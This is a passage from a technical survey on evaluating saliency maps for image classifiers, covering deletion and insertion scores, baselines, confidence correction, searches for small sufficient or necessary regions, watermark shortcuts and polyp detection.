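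Danese and colleagues also give an example of why one baseline is not enough. They compared their full method with a version that covers regions with plain grey while it makes the map. On photographs of industrial defects, the grey version scored better on deletion by 0.042. When they changed the filler in the deletion test to a blur, the full method scored better by 0.024.

### Step size

If each step removes too many pixels, the curve can't show whether a classifier depends on a small region. The wafer study divides the curve into 20 steps, so each step removes about 5% of the pixels. On a grid of 196 patches, that would be about ten patches. A classifier that stops predicting the class after losing one patch would have the same curve as one that stops after losing nine, because both would have stopped by the first measurement.

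The problem grows with the size of the image. Danese and colleagues use steps of 1%, or 502 pixels, for images 224 pixels wide. They also work with images up to 8,192 pixels wide, where 1% is about 671,000 pixels. The evidence may occupy less than 0.01% of such an image, an area smaller than a square about 82 pixels wide, so the first linear step could remove all of it. They therefore space the steps logarithmically, with many small removals at the start and larger ones later.

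Suppose that the steps are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 100% of the image, and that the class probability drops from 1 to 0 all at once. The scale spans five factors of ten, so a class that disappears at 0.01% scores about 0.2, and one that disappears at 1% scores about 0.6. On a linear scale, the areas would be 0.0001 and 0.01, and few people would notice the difference. However, a logarithmic score does not estimate the share of the image that must be removed, and it is not comparable with scores from linear steps.

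Small steps don't help if the map is too coarse to show the region. Many methods divide every image into the same number of cells, so the cells get bigger as the image does. Danese and colleagues tested this on artificial images with a single checkerboard target. At 8,192 pixels, such methods placed their highest-ranked pixel on the target at most 7% of the time.

Their own method succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. It covers 16 large squares one at a time and measures how much each changes the logit. If a square's effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect, the method splits it into four smaller squares and repeats the process on those. They acknowledge that the search can miss redundant evidence, so if a slide contains two tumours, it may ignore both.

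### Pixels or patches

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, replaced single pixels because using larger regions requires an assumption about the size of the features in the image. But their CIFAR-10 images were only 32 pixels wide, so one pixel was about 0.1% of the image. The 9-by-9-pixel squares that Samek and colleagues used cover a similar share of an ImageNet photograph, 0.16%. The share of the image replaced is therefore more informative than the term "pixel" or "patch".

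Patches can exaggerate the size of a small region. A 14 by 14 grid divides an image 224 pixels wide and high into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Suppose a classifier relies on an animal's eye, which measures 10 by 10 pixels, and recognises the animal as long as any part of the eye is visible. If the eye falls inside one patch, the test has to remove 256 pixels to cover it, but if the eye lies where four patches meet, the test has to remove 1,024. The classifier is the same in both cases, so it is worth repeating the test with the grid shifted by half a patch.

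Single pixels avoid this problem, but removing them tends to leave either gaps that a network can fill in from the surroundings or speckle that disturbs the network across the whole image. Compact patches are better for testing the effect of a sticker or a smear.

### How much of the curve to average

Many studies stop before removing the whole image. Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7%, and Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues stopped at 45% in *EvalAttAI* (2023). Danese and colleagues, who worked with microscope slides, removed only the highest-ranked 0.1% to 10% of tissue patches.

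The cut-off has a large effect on the deletion score. Suppose a classifier gives the class a probability of $p$ through the first 36 of 196 removals and zero from the 37th on. Its deletion score is $p$ over the first 20 removals, $36p/88=0.41p$ over the first 88 (about 45% of the image), and $0.18p$ over the whole image. A classifier whose probability drops to zero at the first removal and stays there scores zero at all three cut-offs.

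A short curve is therefore the better choice for detecting dependence on a small region, and it leaves out images that are mostly filler. But it can't rank classifiers that keep predicting the same class beyond the cut-off, since they all score about $p$. Scores computed with different cut-offs are not comparable.

### Probability, logit or label

A network converts its logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

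$$p_y=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which is nearly flat when one class is far ahead. In a network with two classes, a lead of 8 gives a probability of 0.9997. Losing half of this lead reduces the probability only to 0.982, and losing all of it reduces it to 0.5. So if a small region supplies half of the lead, covering it hardly affects the probability curve, even though the network is now much closer to changing its mind. A curve of logits would show the loss clearly.

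Logits have two problems of their own. First, the logit of the original class gives no information about the other classes. In the example with the grey square, the logit for "goldfish" stayed at 5 while the label changed. The difference between this logit and the highest of the others would be more useful. Second, logits have no fixed scale, so raw logits are unsuitable for comparing networks. Doubling every logit in a network leaves all its labels the same but doubles any score based on logits.

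The simplest way to check whether the label stays the same is to record it along with the probability, and to report how much of the image had been removed when the label first changed. Nielsen and colleagues did something similar by plotting accuracy instead of probability.

### Early checks on reliability

Tomsett and colleagues were among the first to check whether these tests are reliable. They trained one small network on CIFAR-10 and applied four mapping methods to it, along with an edge detector that ignores the network. They borrowed statistics from psychological testing, where the usual worry is that two examiners will grade the same person differently. They treated the images as the examiners and the mapping methods as the tests.

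One of the statistics, Krippendorff's alpha, measures whether the images agree on which method is best:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image yields the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings might as well be random. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the scores can be unreliable for individual maps, vary a lot between images, and depend on details such as whether the filler is the data set's mean or a random colour. They also found that the tests they examined did not measure the same underlying idea of fidelity. Much of the later work on baselines confirms their concern about the filler.

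In 2022, Gomez and colleagues plotted a network's internal features for 100 bird photographs as they masked or blurred them during the tests, alongside the features of 500 unaltered photographs. With 40% of an image masked, its features were already far from the unaltered ones. Blurring also moved the features away, though apparently less.

Their comparison of methods includes a caution that a map which looks concentrated on a small area does not prove that the network relies on a small area. They defined sparsity as a map's highest value divided by its average, so a map with one narrow peak has a high sparsity. BR-NPA, a network that produces its own maps, had the highest sparsity, 16.0, and the best deletion and insertion scores. But ProtoTree, with the second-highest sparsity at 13.8, had the second-worst deletion score.

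### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

All these choices affect comparisons between maps of a single network. Comparisons between networks also involve differences in confidence, and Nourelahi and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much this matters.

Nourelahi and colleagues tested the five ordinary networks, their five adversarially trained counterparts, and two versions of ResNet-50 trained with AdvProp, a procedure that uses ordinary and adversarial images together. All 12 are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers made maps with nine methods, or eight where the architecture did not allow the ninth. They used 2,000 photographs that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained version of an architecture classified correctly, excluding those in which the object filled more than half of the frame. In the insertion and deletion tests, they used zeros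 as the baseline and changed 448 pixels at a time.

Adversarial accuracy in the table below is the share of images that a network still classified correctly after a seven-step attack that could spread a small change over the whole image. The scores are averages over the mapping methods.

| Network | Training | Mean confidence | Adversarial accuracy | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
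|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ordinary | 0.79 | 0.18% | 0.074 | 0.582 |
| AlexNet | adversarial | 0.41 | 22.27% | 0.030 | 0.333 |
| GoogLeNet | ordinary | 0.78 | 0.08% | 0.073 | 0.632 |
| GoogLeNet | adversarial | 0.49 | 31.23% | 0.051 | 0.428 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.89 | 0.35% | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 0.56 | 36.11% | 0.057 | 0.496 |
| DenseNet-161 | ordinary | 0.90 | 0.51% | 0.135 | 0.780 |
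| DenseNet-161 | adversarial | 0.66 | 41.76% | 0.054 | 0.579 |
| MobileNet-v2 | ordinary | 0.87 | 0.01% | 0.086 | 0.611 |
| MobileNet-v2 | adversarial | 0.41 | 29.65% | 0.034 | 0.338 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvProp, 5 attack steps | 0.90 | 73.55% | 0.121 | 0.796 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvProp, 1 attack step | 0.91 | 69.02% | 0.112 | 0.778 |

In all five pairs, the ordinary network has the better insertion score and the adversarially trained network has the better deletion score. So the scores don't track robustness. Someone who took a high insertion score as a sign of robustness, or a low deletion score as a sign of fragility, would choose the ordinary networks, which almost any attack defeats, over the adversarially trained ones.

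Confidence explains much of this pattern. Besides the correlation of 0.88 between the networks' mean confidence and mean deletion score, Nourelahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between confidence and deletion score for individual images. In one of their examples, a photograph of a pay phone, the ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet have very similar maps. The adversarially trained version's map scores better on deletion and the ordinary version's map scores better on insertion, because the ordinary version's probabilities are higher throughout.

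The AdvProp networks illustrate this even better because they are far more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 but just as confident. They withstand about 70% of the attacks, compared with 0.35% for the ordinary network, yet their deletion scores, 0.112 and 0.121, are close to its 0.108.

The networks differ much less on tests that don't use the class probability. Nourelahi and colleagues also checked whether the highest-ranked pixel of each map fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks differed significantly only when the maps came from gradient-based methods.

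The study didn't measure how large a region each network needs or what happens when someone covers part of the image, so it provides no reason to attribute the differences in score to region size. It is strong evidence that raw scores are a poor guide to adversarial robustness, but it doesn't show how they relate to occlusion robustness.

### Correcting for confidence

The simplest correction is to divide each score by the probability of the class on the intact image. Suppose that two models have curves of exactly the same shape. Both lose the class at the 37th of 196 removals and regain it at the 4th insertion, and the probability is zero whenever the class is lost. One model starts at 0.89 and the other at 0.56, like the two versions of ResNet-50. For a starting probability of $p$,

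$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{36p}{196},\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac{193p}{196}.$$

| Starting probability | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion divided by start | Insertion divided by start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.163 | 0.876 | 0.184 | 0.985 |
| 0.56 | 0.103 | 0.551 | 0.184 | 0.985 |

Before the correction, the less confident model has the better deletion score and the worse insertion score, the pattern Nourelahi and colleagues found. After the correction, the two models have equal scores, as they should.

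We can try the same correction on the real networks by dividing the average scores in the large table by the average confidence. This is approximate, since we should divide image by image. Across the five pairs, the mean deletion score is 0.095 for the ordinary networks and 0.045 for the adversarially trained ones. Dividing by confidence changes these to 0.111 and 0.089, so the gap shrinks from 53% to 20%. The mean insertion scores rise from 0.666 and 0.435 to 0.787 and 0.855, and the adversarially trained network now has the better insertion score in every pair. Confidence thus seems to account for the ordinary networks' entire advantage on insertion and more than half of the adversarially trained networks' advantage on deletion.

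Dividing by the starting probability works perfectly only if the curve ends at zero. Classifier B's probability dropped only to 0.05, and its deletion score was 0.215 with a start of 0.95 and 0.144 with a start of 0.56. Division gives 0.227 and 0.257, which are not equal. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* uses a correction that also allows for the end of the curve. It takes the average probability curve over all the test images and rescales it with its own maximum and minimum,

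$$\tilde f=\frac{f-f_{\min}}{f_{\max}-f_{\min}},$$

before computing the area. For B the result is 0.184 with either start.

This correction can go wrong when a curve hardly falls. If covering a tenth of the image reduces the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 and the test stops there, the rescaled curve runs from 1 to 0 and looks like a complete collapse. The same can happen on a full curve if the filler counts as evidence for the class, because the probability then stays high to the end. Publishing the maximum and minimum next to the corrected score is safer.

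Nielsen and colleagues' results suggest that confidence is not the only reason why insertion and deletion disagree. They compared an ordinary ResNet18, a version trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. Since they recorded accuracy, a network's confidence did not enter the curves directly, and they divided each curve by the accuracy under random pixel removal. The two tests still contradicted each other. On the ordinary network, integrated gradients was the best of six methods on deletion and the worst on insertion, while Grad-CAM was the worst on deletion and the best on insertion. (They took the Grad-CAM maps from the first convolutional layer, which is an unusual choice.)

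Nielsen and colleagues blame the replaced pixels and propose a test without holes. It adds a small multiple of the saliency map $a$ to the image again and again,

$$x_{s+1}=x_s+\varepsilon a,$$

with $\varepsilon=0.1$, and records how quickly accuracy falls. They found no general advantage for the robust networks over four data sets, although the Bayesian network did best when the map was the plain gradient. This test avoids missingness bias, but many adversarial attacks also move an image along a gradient. Maps based on gradients therefore have a built-in advantage, and a network that is easy to attack may appear easy to explain.

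### When the map changes along with the model

Researchers often use a different mapping method for each network they compare, and correcting for confidence does not solve this problem. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* compares the network it introduces, which produces maps as part of its calculations, with a standard transformer that needs a separate method such as Grad-CAM. The new network has the best corrected scores, but these could be due to its maps, the way it uses the image, or both.

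The wafer study shows how to separate the two. In its main comparison, the vision transformer ViT-Tiny has a deletion score of 0.211, while three other networks score between 0.432 and 0.525. ViT-Tiny's maps come from Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all its layers, and the other networks' maps come from Grad-CAM.

The study then applied RISE to all four networks, using 198 wafers and one training run of each:

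| Network | Deletion, usual method | Insertion, usual method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.689 | 0.093 | 0.818 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.096 | 0.823 |
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.531 | 0.091 | 0.858 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.501 | 0.130 | 0.823 |

ViT-Tiny's advantage disappears when the same mapping method is used for all the networks. The others also lose their class when fairly few pixels are removed, but Grad-CAM had failed to find those pixels. Its maps for ResNet18 had a red blob in the upper left corner of nearly every wafer, whatever the defect. The curves were slow because the maps were wrong, so they were not evidence of robustness.

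The filler also changes this comparison. When the study replaced zeros with a blur and went back to the usual methods, the deletion scores were 0.559 for ResNet18, 0.681 for DenseNet121, 0.693 for ViT-Tiny and 0.700 for Swin-Tiny. ViT-Tiny fell from first place to third. The paper suggests that blurring a compact cluster of defective chips may leave enough of it visible for the network to recognise. If so, a blurred baseline hides the kind of dependence on a small region that a safety check should find.

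Using RISE for every network does not always solve the problem. The study repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. ResNet18's deletion score was higher with RISE (0.886) than with Grad-CAM (0.413), while ViT-Tiny's was lower with RISE (0.656) than with Attention Rollout (0.770). Using finer masks for RISE did not help.

A steep deletion curve is evidence of fragility, but a gradual one may only mean that the map is bad. It therefore makes sense to run several mapping methods on each network and keep the lowest deletion score. On MVTec AD, the lowest scores are 0.413 for ResNet18, 0.509 for Swin-Tiny, 0.656 for ViT-Tiny and 0.671 for DenseNet121. Even these may be too high, because an untried method could find a smaller region.

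## Finding the small regions a classifier depends on

The deletion test can miss a small decisive region if the saliency map ranks it too low. A direct search, which doesn't need a map, covers many parts of the image and checks the classifier's output each time. The order can be fixed or depend on how the classifier responds. This takes far more runs, but each result is easy to verify by covering the same region with the same filler and seeing whether the label changes.

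Most published searches look for sufficient regions. A sticker that hides evidence changes the label only if it covers a necessary region, so it matters whether a study has found a sufficient region or a necessary one.

### Sliding a cover over the image

The simplest search for a necessary region moves a square cover across the picture.

1. Choose a filler and a cover size. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, a cover 32 pixels wide hides 2% of the area.
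2. Place the cover in the top left corner, run the classifier, and record the label and the lead of the original class over the next one.
3. Move the cover by 8 pixels and repeat until it has visited the whole image. This takes 25 × 25 = 625 runs.
4. If the label never changed, start again with a larger cover. If it did change, try smaller covers around those positions until the label holds.

The smallest square that changes the label gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest necessary region, because that region may be thin or irregular. The search also misses redundant evidence, such as the two identical street signs. That label would change only if both signs were covered at once, and 625 positions give 195,000 pairs to test.

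Counting the positions where the label changes can reveal differences between classifiers with the same deletion score. In the goldfish example, classifiers A and C both have a deletion score of 0.050, but covering one patch changes A's label at 4 of the 196 positions and C's at 40. It never changes B's label.

Many current networks allow a cheaper first look. Near the end they have a coarse grid of features, often 7 by 7 cells, which they average before a linear layer turns the average into logits. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that applying the linear layer to each cell and then averaging gives the same result,

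$$z_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{c,i},$$

where $z_{c,i}$ is the logit of class $c$ computed from cell $i$ alone. One run therefore provides logits for every cell, and the cells with the largest leads are good places to start covering. But the position of a cell is not always the position of the evidence, because cells exchange information. In the transformer Swin, the correct class came first in at least one background cell in 89.2% of ImageNet photographs. When Karjauv covered the object, this fell to 35.8%.

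### Backward selection

Backward selection finds a sufficient region by removing whatever the classifier can do without. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used it to find what they call sufficient input subsets:

1. Mask one pixel, record the probability of the class, and put the pixel back. Do this for every pixel.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss hurt the probability least.
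3. Repeat both steps with the remaining pixels until the whole image is masked, and keep a list of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, and stop when the probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.99.

The restored pixels are the sufficient region. Working backward from the full image keeps patches that matter only in combination. Classifier A needs all four patches of its block, so removing any one of them immediately lowers its confidence, and the search keeps all four until the end. A search that started from a blank image and added the most helpful patch each time would have no way to identify the first three, because confidence wouldn't rise until the fourth was added.

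For an image of $p$ pixels, the procedure takes $p(p+1)/2$ runs. That is a feasible 524,800 for a 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 image, but about 4 billion for an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

For large images, Carter and colleagues therefore use a batched version that relies on gradients. Each round uses one backward pass through the network to calculate how masking each pixel slightly more would change the class probability. It then masks the 100 pixels that, according to the gradient, would lower the probability least. A photograph needs about 900 rounds, and a batch of 32 takes a minute or two. The final region may be larger than necessary, because the gradient describes a tiny change to one pixel while each round masks 100 pixels completely. The region is still certain to be sufficient, because the last step runs the network on it.

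To look for more regions, mask the entire region just found and run the procedure again on what is left, until the rest of the image no longer reaches the threshold. In the goldfish example, the two searches give these results:

| Classifier | Single patches that change the label when covered | Patches in the smallest sufficient region | Separate sufficient regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
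| B | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 1 |

A and B have equally small sufficient regions, but B has ten that don't overlap. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues looked for only one region per image, so their results there show how small a sufficient region can be, but not how much of an image can be removed before the network's prediction changes.

### When scattered pixels are enough

Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ran backward selection on every test image that a network classified with at least 99% confidence. On average, between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels were enough to keep the confidence at 99%. That is about 25 pixels, often scattered over the image.

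Overconfidence explains only part of this. After the researchers recalibrated the networks' probabilities, the average region grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. It grew to 8.3% for VGG16, but only 23 images still reached the threshold.

People classify images poorly from so few pixels. Four participants tried to classify 100 images with only the top 5% of pixels left, and were right 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. They reached 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. The networks were about as accurate on the 5% subsets as on full images, and slightly more confident. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that pixels that are meaningless to a person serve as strong evidence for a class in a classifier.

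The subsets are also specific to each network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting point, 27.5% for VGG16 and 29.2% for ResNet20.

Carter and colleagues nevertheless argue that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the data set, because new networks can learn from them. They trained networks from scratch on the 5% subsets and tested them on the subsets of the test images. These are the accuracies:

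| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The retraining experiment doesn't prove that 5% of the pixels hold nearly everything a classifier needs, because the choice of pixels probably reveals the answer of the network that selected them. That network had seen the whole image and kept the pixels that favoured its own answer. Accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than which one learned from them. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected by ResNet18 reaches 94.9%, higher than the 92.5% of an ordinary ResNet20 on complete images. Sparse pixels do carry some information without this selection, since networks trained on random 5% subsets reached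 50% to 54%.

On ImageNet, the batched search found that an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the image's pixels for 90% confidence. The class average ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". In an image of a pizza, these pixels traced the plate and the table, and in an image of a street sign, they lay in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, they clustered along the borders.

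The border result needs some caution because the search method affects where the selected pixels lie. On CIFAR-10, the batched search also produced subsets full of edge pixels, while the slower search mostly did not. The slower search gave ResNet20 a cluster along the bottom edge, but this was due to how it broke ties, and breaking them randomly moved the pixels toward the centre. The border pixels are sufficient for the network, but other pixels may be just as good.

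Carter and colleagues also found that the pixel subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold. This is surprising because the networks were less confident when they were wrong, which should have made the subsets larger. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that relying on very few pixels harms accuracy.

### When a compact region is enough

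In experiments, a classifier can keep its label when only a few scattered pixels remain, but stickers and smears cover connected areas. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested connected areas by cropping squares from 500 ImageNet photographs. They enlarged every crop of a given size to the network's input size, classified it, and counted the result as correct if the true class was among the top five predictions. They then compared each crop with neighbouring crops that were either shifted by one pixel or smaller by two pixels.

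Many answers changed between crops that people could hardly tell apart. When the crops were a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, at least one small change switched ResNet's answer between correct and incorrect for nearly 8% of them. For about 0.4%, the answer switched whichever way the researchers shrank the crop. Even when the crops were four fifths as wide as the shorter side, the answer could switch for almost 2%. Changes from wrong to right were about as common as changes from right to wrong.

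Shifting a crop by one pixel removes a row or column on one side and adds one on the other, but it also moves everything in between. Networks are known to be sensitive to an object's position, so Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of position separately. They gave a CIFAR-10 network larger pooling regions, which make a feature's exact position matter less. The network's predictions then hardly changed when an image moved across a black background, but moving the edges of a crop still changed them nearly as often as before. So the edge pixels do seem to matter. The result mainly concerns crops, though, and a small crop has already lost most of the evidence that might have kept the label from changing in the full photograph.

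More recent searches find that current networks also need only a small part of an image to give it the same label. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* compares 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its program, ReX, divides an image into four parts, masks every combination of them, and subdivides the parts that help to keep the label. After 20 rounds, each with different random divisions, it ranks the pixels and restores them in that order on a blank image until the original label is again the top prediction.

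A version of ConvNeXt needed the smallest share of the image, an average of 5.0%. EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, needed an average of 5.4%, and the three Inception networks needed between 23% and 25%. The regions also differed in position. The paper measures the overlap between regions for the best network of each family with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for regions that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. The averages were between 0.14 and 0.30.

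The paper calls the large networks "myopic" and suggests that they may be overfitted. It also says that a small region seems to be a good indicator of robustness to the masked images that the search produces. Both interpretations are reasonable, because a network that recognises a peacock with 95% of the picture blanked out can cope with a lot of missing information. This does not show whether it could cope with losing the other 5% instead, and the study examines only the highest-ranked region in each image.

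Its finding on errors contradicts the earlier one. Regions were slightly larger for wrong answers, by about 2.6% of the image. ReX only requires the label to rank first, at any confidence, while Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence. The networks and images also differed. Until someone runs both searches on the same networks, the size of a sufficient region is a doubtful way to spot mistakes.

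A third approach optimises the whole region at once. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how much of it to keep, and fills the rest with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. Over 2,000 steps, the method adjusts these values to keep the network's output close to the original while penalising the total amount kept. It works on both transformers and ConvNeXt networks. The paper finds that the two types of network often need different parts of the image, even when the method preserves their outputs equally well.

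Trędowicz and colleagues claim only that the regions are sufficient with this filler. Since the filler is partly a blurred copy, a region found this way could be too small to work on a blank background.

### From sufficient regions to necessary ones

None of these results shows that covering a small patch would change the label. The quickest check is to cover the sufficient region in the otherwise intact image and run the classifier once. Covering the region would change the goldfish label for A but not for B.

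Sufficient regions also set a lower limit on the size of a necessary region, provided that restoring original pixels never makes the classifier lose the original label. A cover that changes the label must then hide part of every sufficient region, so if there are ten that don't overlap, it must hide at least ten patches. This limit can be far below the true number, which is 37 for B, but a sliding cover gives only an upper limit, so using both bounds the size from both sides. Position also matters, because a single small sticker can't reach two sufficient regions at opposite ends of the image.

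Real networks don't fully meet the condition. The networks in Carter and colleagues' study were more confident when shown 5% of the pixels than when shown all of them, so restoring pixels sometimes lowered their confidence. The lower limit is best treated as a guess to check with actual covers.

Jiang and colleagues' counts of minimal patch sets are the best evidence of how much redundancy real networks have. The last column below gives the number of reduced versions of these sets that kept at least half of the original probability.

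| Network | Sets per image | Patches per set, out of 49 | Reduced sets per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Convolutional networks with newer training have more sets of patches that are each enough for a classification, and those sets are smaller. Transformers such as Swin-T need larger sets but lose confidence slowly as patches are removed. A distilled transformer, which is trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, behaves more like that network. ConvNeXt-T is protected in both ways, because it has many small sets and also loses confidence slowly.

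Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to normalisation, the step that rescales a network's internal values. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation cut the number of reduced sets from 3,090 to 673 in a variant of ConvNeXt-T, and from 4,276 to 943 in a variant of Swin-T. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong features dominate the output, and that relying on a few local features might make a network easier to attack, though they say they lack the evidence to settle this.

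The number of sets overstates the redundancy because the sets overlap. Ten sets of six patches would need 60 patches to avoid overlapping, and the grid has only 49. If all the sets contain the patch with the bird's eye, covering that patch breaks all ten. The number of sets that share no patch would be more informative.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* also objects that a set can pass the 90% threshold without producing the original label. If the label's original probability was at least 0.56, a passing set gives it more than half of the total probability, so it still ranks first. If the original probability was 0.3, a set that gives the label 0.27 would pass even if it gave another class 0.4. The objection is more serious for the reduced sets, because keeping half of the original probability can never guarantee that the label ranks first.

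The background can provide redundancy too. Karjauv covered the labelled objects in ImageNet photographs and looked at the remaining cells of five current classifiers. In 25% to 38% of the images, depending on the network, the correct class still came first in at least one background cell. This shows that evidence outside the object is common, but the classifier may not keep the correct label when the object is covered, because one cell out of dozens rarely decides the label.

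### Tags, watermarks and padding

The best-known case of a small mark determining a classifier's output comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag at the bottom, usually in the left corner, and nobody seems to have noticed for years. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found the tag by examining the relevance maps of a Fisher vector classifier (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). This older kind of model summarises local image features and passes them to a linear classifier.

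They then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, so the tag was necessary in that picture. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. The tag could therefore override the evidence of a car, although the meadow may have helped. Most studies of such marks do not test both removal and insertion. To prove that the tag alone is sufficient, they would have to show that the classifier also labels a blank image a horse when the tag is added.

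The same experiment includes a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. Removing the tag barely changed its prediction. Yet the two models had similar average precision on horses in the test set, at 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such scores are misleading because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so they contain the same marks.

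Neural networks can learn the watermark too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that it has high relevance for the class "horse" in a VGG16 network trained on the same photographs. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a model trained to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet pictures, and some of the model's heat maps highlight the watermark instead of the horse. Both results are based on maps, which are a good reason to remove the watermark and test the effect but can't replace that test.

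Lapuschkin and colleagues found one shortcut in their own neural network. They had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border, which usually added a strip of plain blue to pictures of aeroplanes. The network had learned to use this strip, and changing the kind of padding strongly affected its output. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through the maps by eye, but found it with a program that groups the maps of a whole class, so that an unusual strategy appears as its own group. The same program grouped the horse pictures by whether the classifier relied on the horse and rider, on hurdles and other surroundings, or on the tag. Delzer and Bender found that the program works poorly when the feature is complex or when very few images lack it.

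Medical images have similar marks. Delzer and Bender list, among other cases, a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital. The markers predicted pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than at others.

### When a tiny region is the right evidence

Sometimes a classifier should depend on a tiny region. If a photograph of the colon shows one small polyp, the area showing it is the only evidence of a polyp, so covering that area should change the label. A doctor couldn't see the covered polyp either, whereas a person could still recognize the goldfish with one patch covered. The user may still need a warning that something is blocking the view.

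In practice it is hard to establish that a classifier relies on the lesion. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, trained nine networks to detect polyps and tested their maps on 1,000 images with outlined polyps. The main network gave 172 of these images a calibrated score of at least 0.90. In these confident cases, the highest point of the map was outside the outline in 50.6% of images with Grad-CAM and 62.2% with Grad-CAM++, but in only 5.8% with HiResCAM and 4.1% with Eigen-CAM. The network and images were the same each time, so a reviewer could have reached opposite conclusions about the network by choosing a different map. With Grad-CAM, the result also depended on the training run, with the highest point falling outside the outline in 10.5% to 93.0% of these 172 images across the nine networks.

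In the deletion test, a fall in the polyp logit did not prove that a map had found the evidence. Replacing the top fifth of the pixels with the average colour lowered the logit by between 0.52 and 1.69, depending on the map, but replacing a random fifth lowered it by 1.91. A more direct experiment would cover the outlined polyp and then an area of healthy tissue of the same size and shape.

This network may not have learned to recognise ordinary polyps at all, because 702 of its 721 positive training images showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed before removal. In the test set, it detected 98% of 149 dyed polyps but only two of six ordinary ones. All 18 of its false alarms were images of dyed tissue left after a removal. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco consider this consistent with reliance on the dye, but they can't say which feature determined the result for any particular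 image. A network that relied on the dye might do very well on an occlusion test, because dye spreads over a much larger area than a polyp and is harder to hide.

A classifier can also fail by giving a small object too little weight. Suppose a network averages the logits from 49 cells, and each of the 48 healthy cells scores "no polyp" half a logit above "polyp". The cell with the polyp must then score "polyp" more than 24 logits above "no polyp" for the network to classify the image correctly. Karjauv found signs of this problem on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs. A ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of them correctly, but for 38.9% of them, the correct class ranked first in at least one cell. This measure is generous because a single cell is enough, but it suggests that the network often detects the right object and the other cells then outweigh it in the average.

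## Testing robustness directly

A search can show that the label of one photograph depends on one patch. Judging a classifier also requires knowing how often it fails across a set of images when regions chosen without a saliency map are covered.

### Average and worst position

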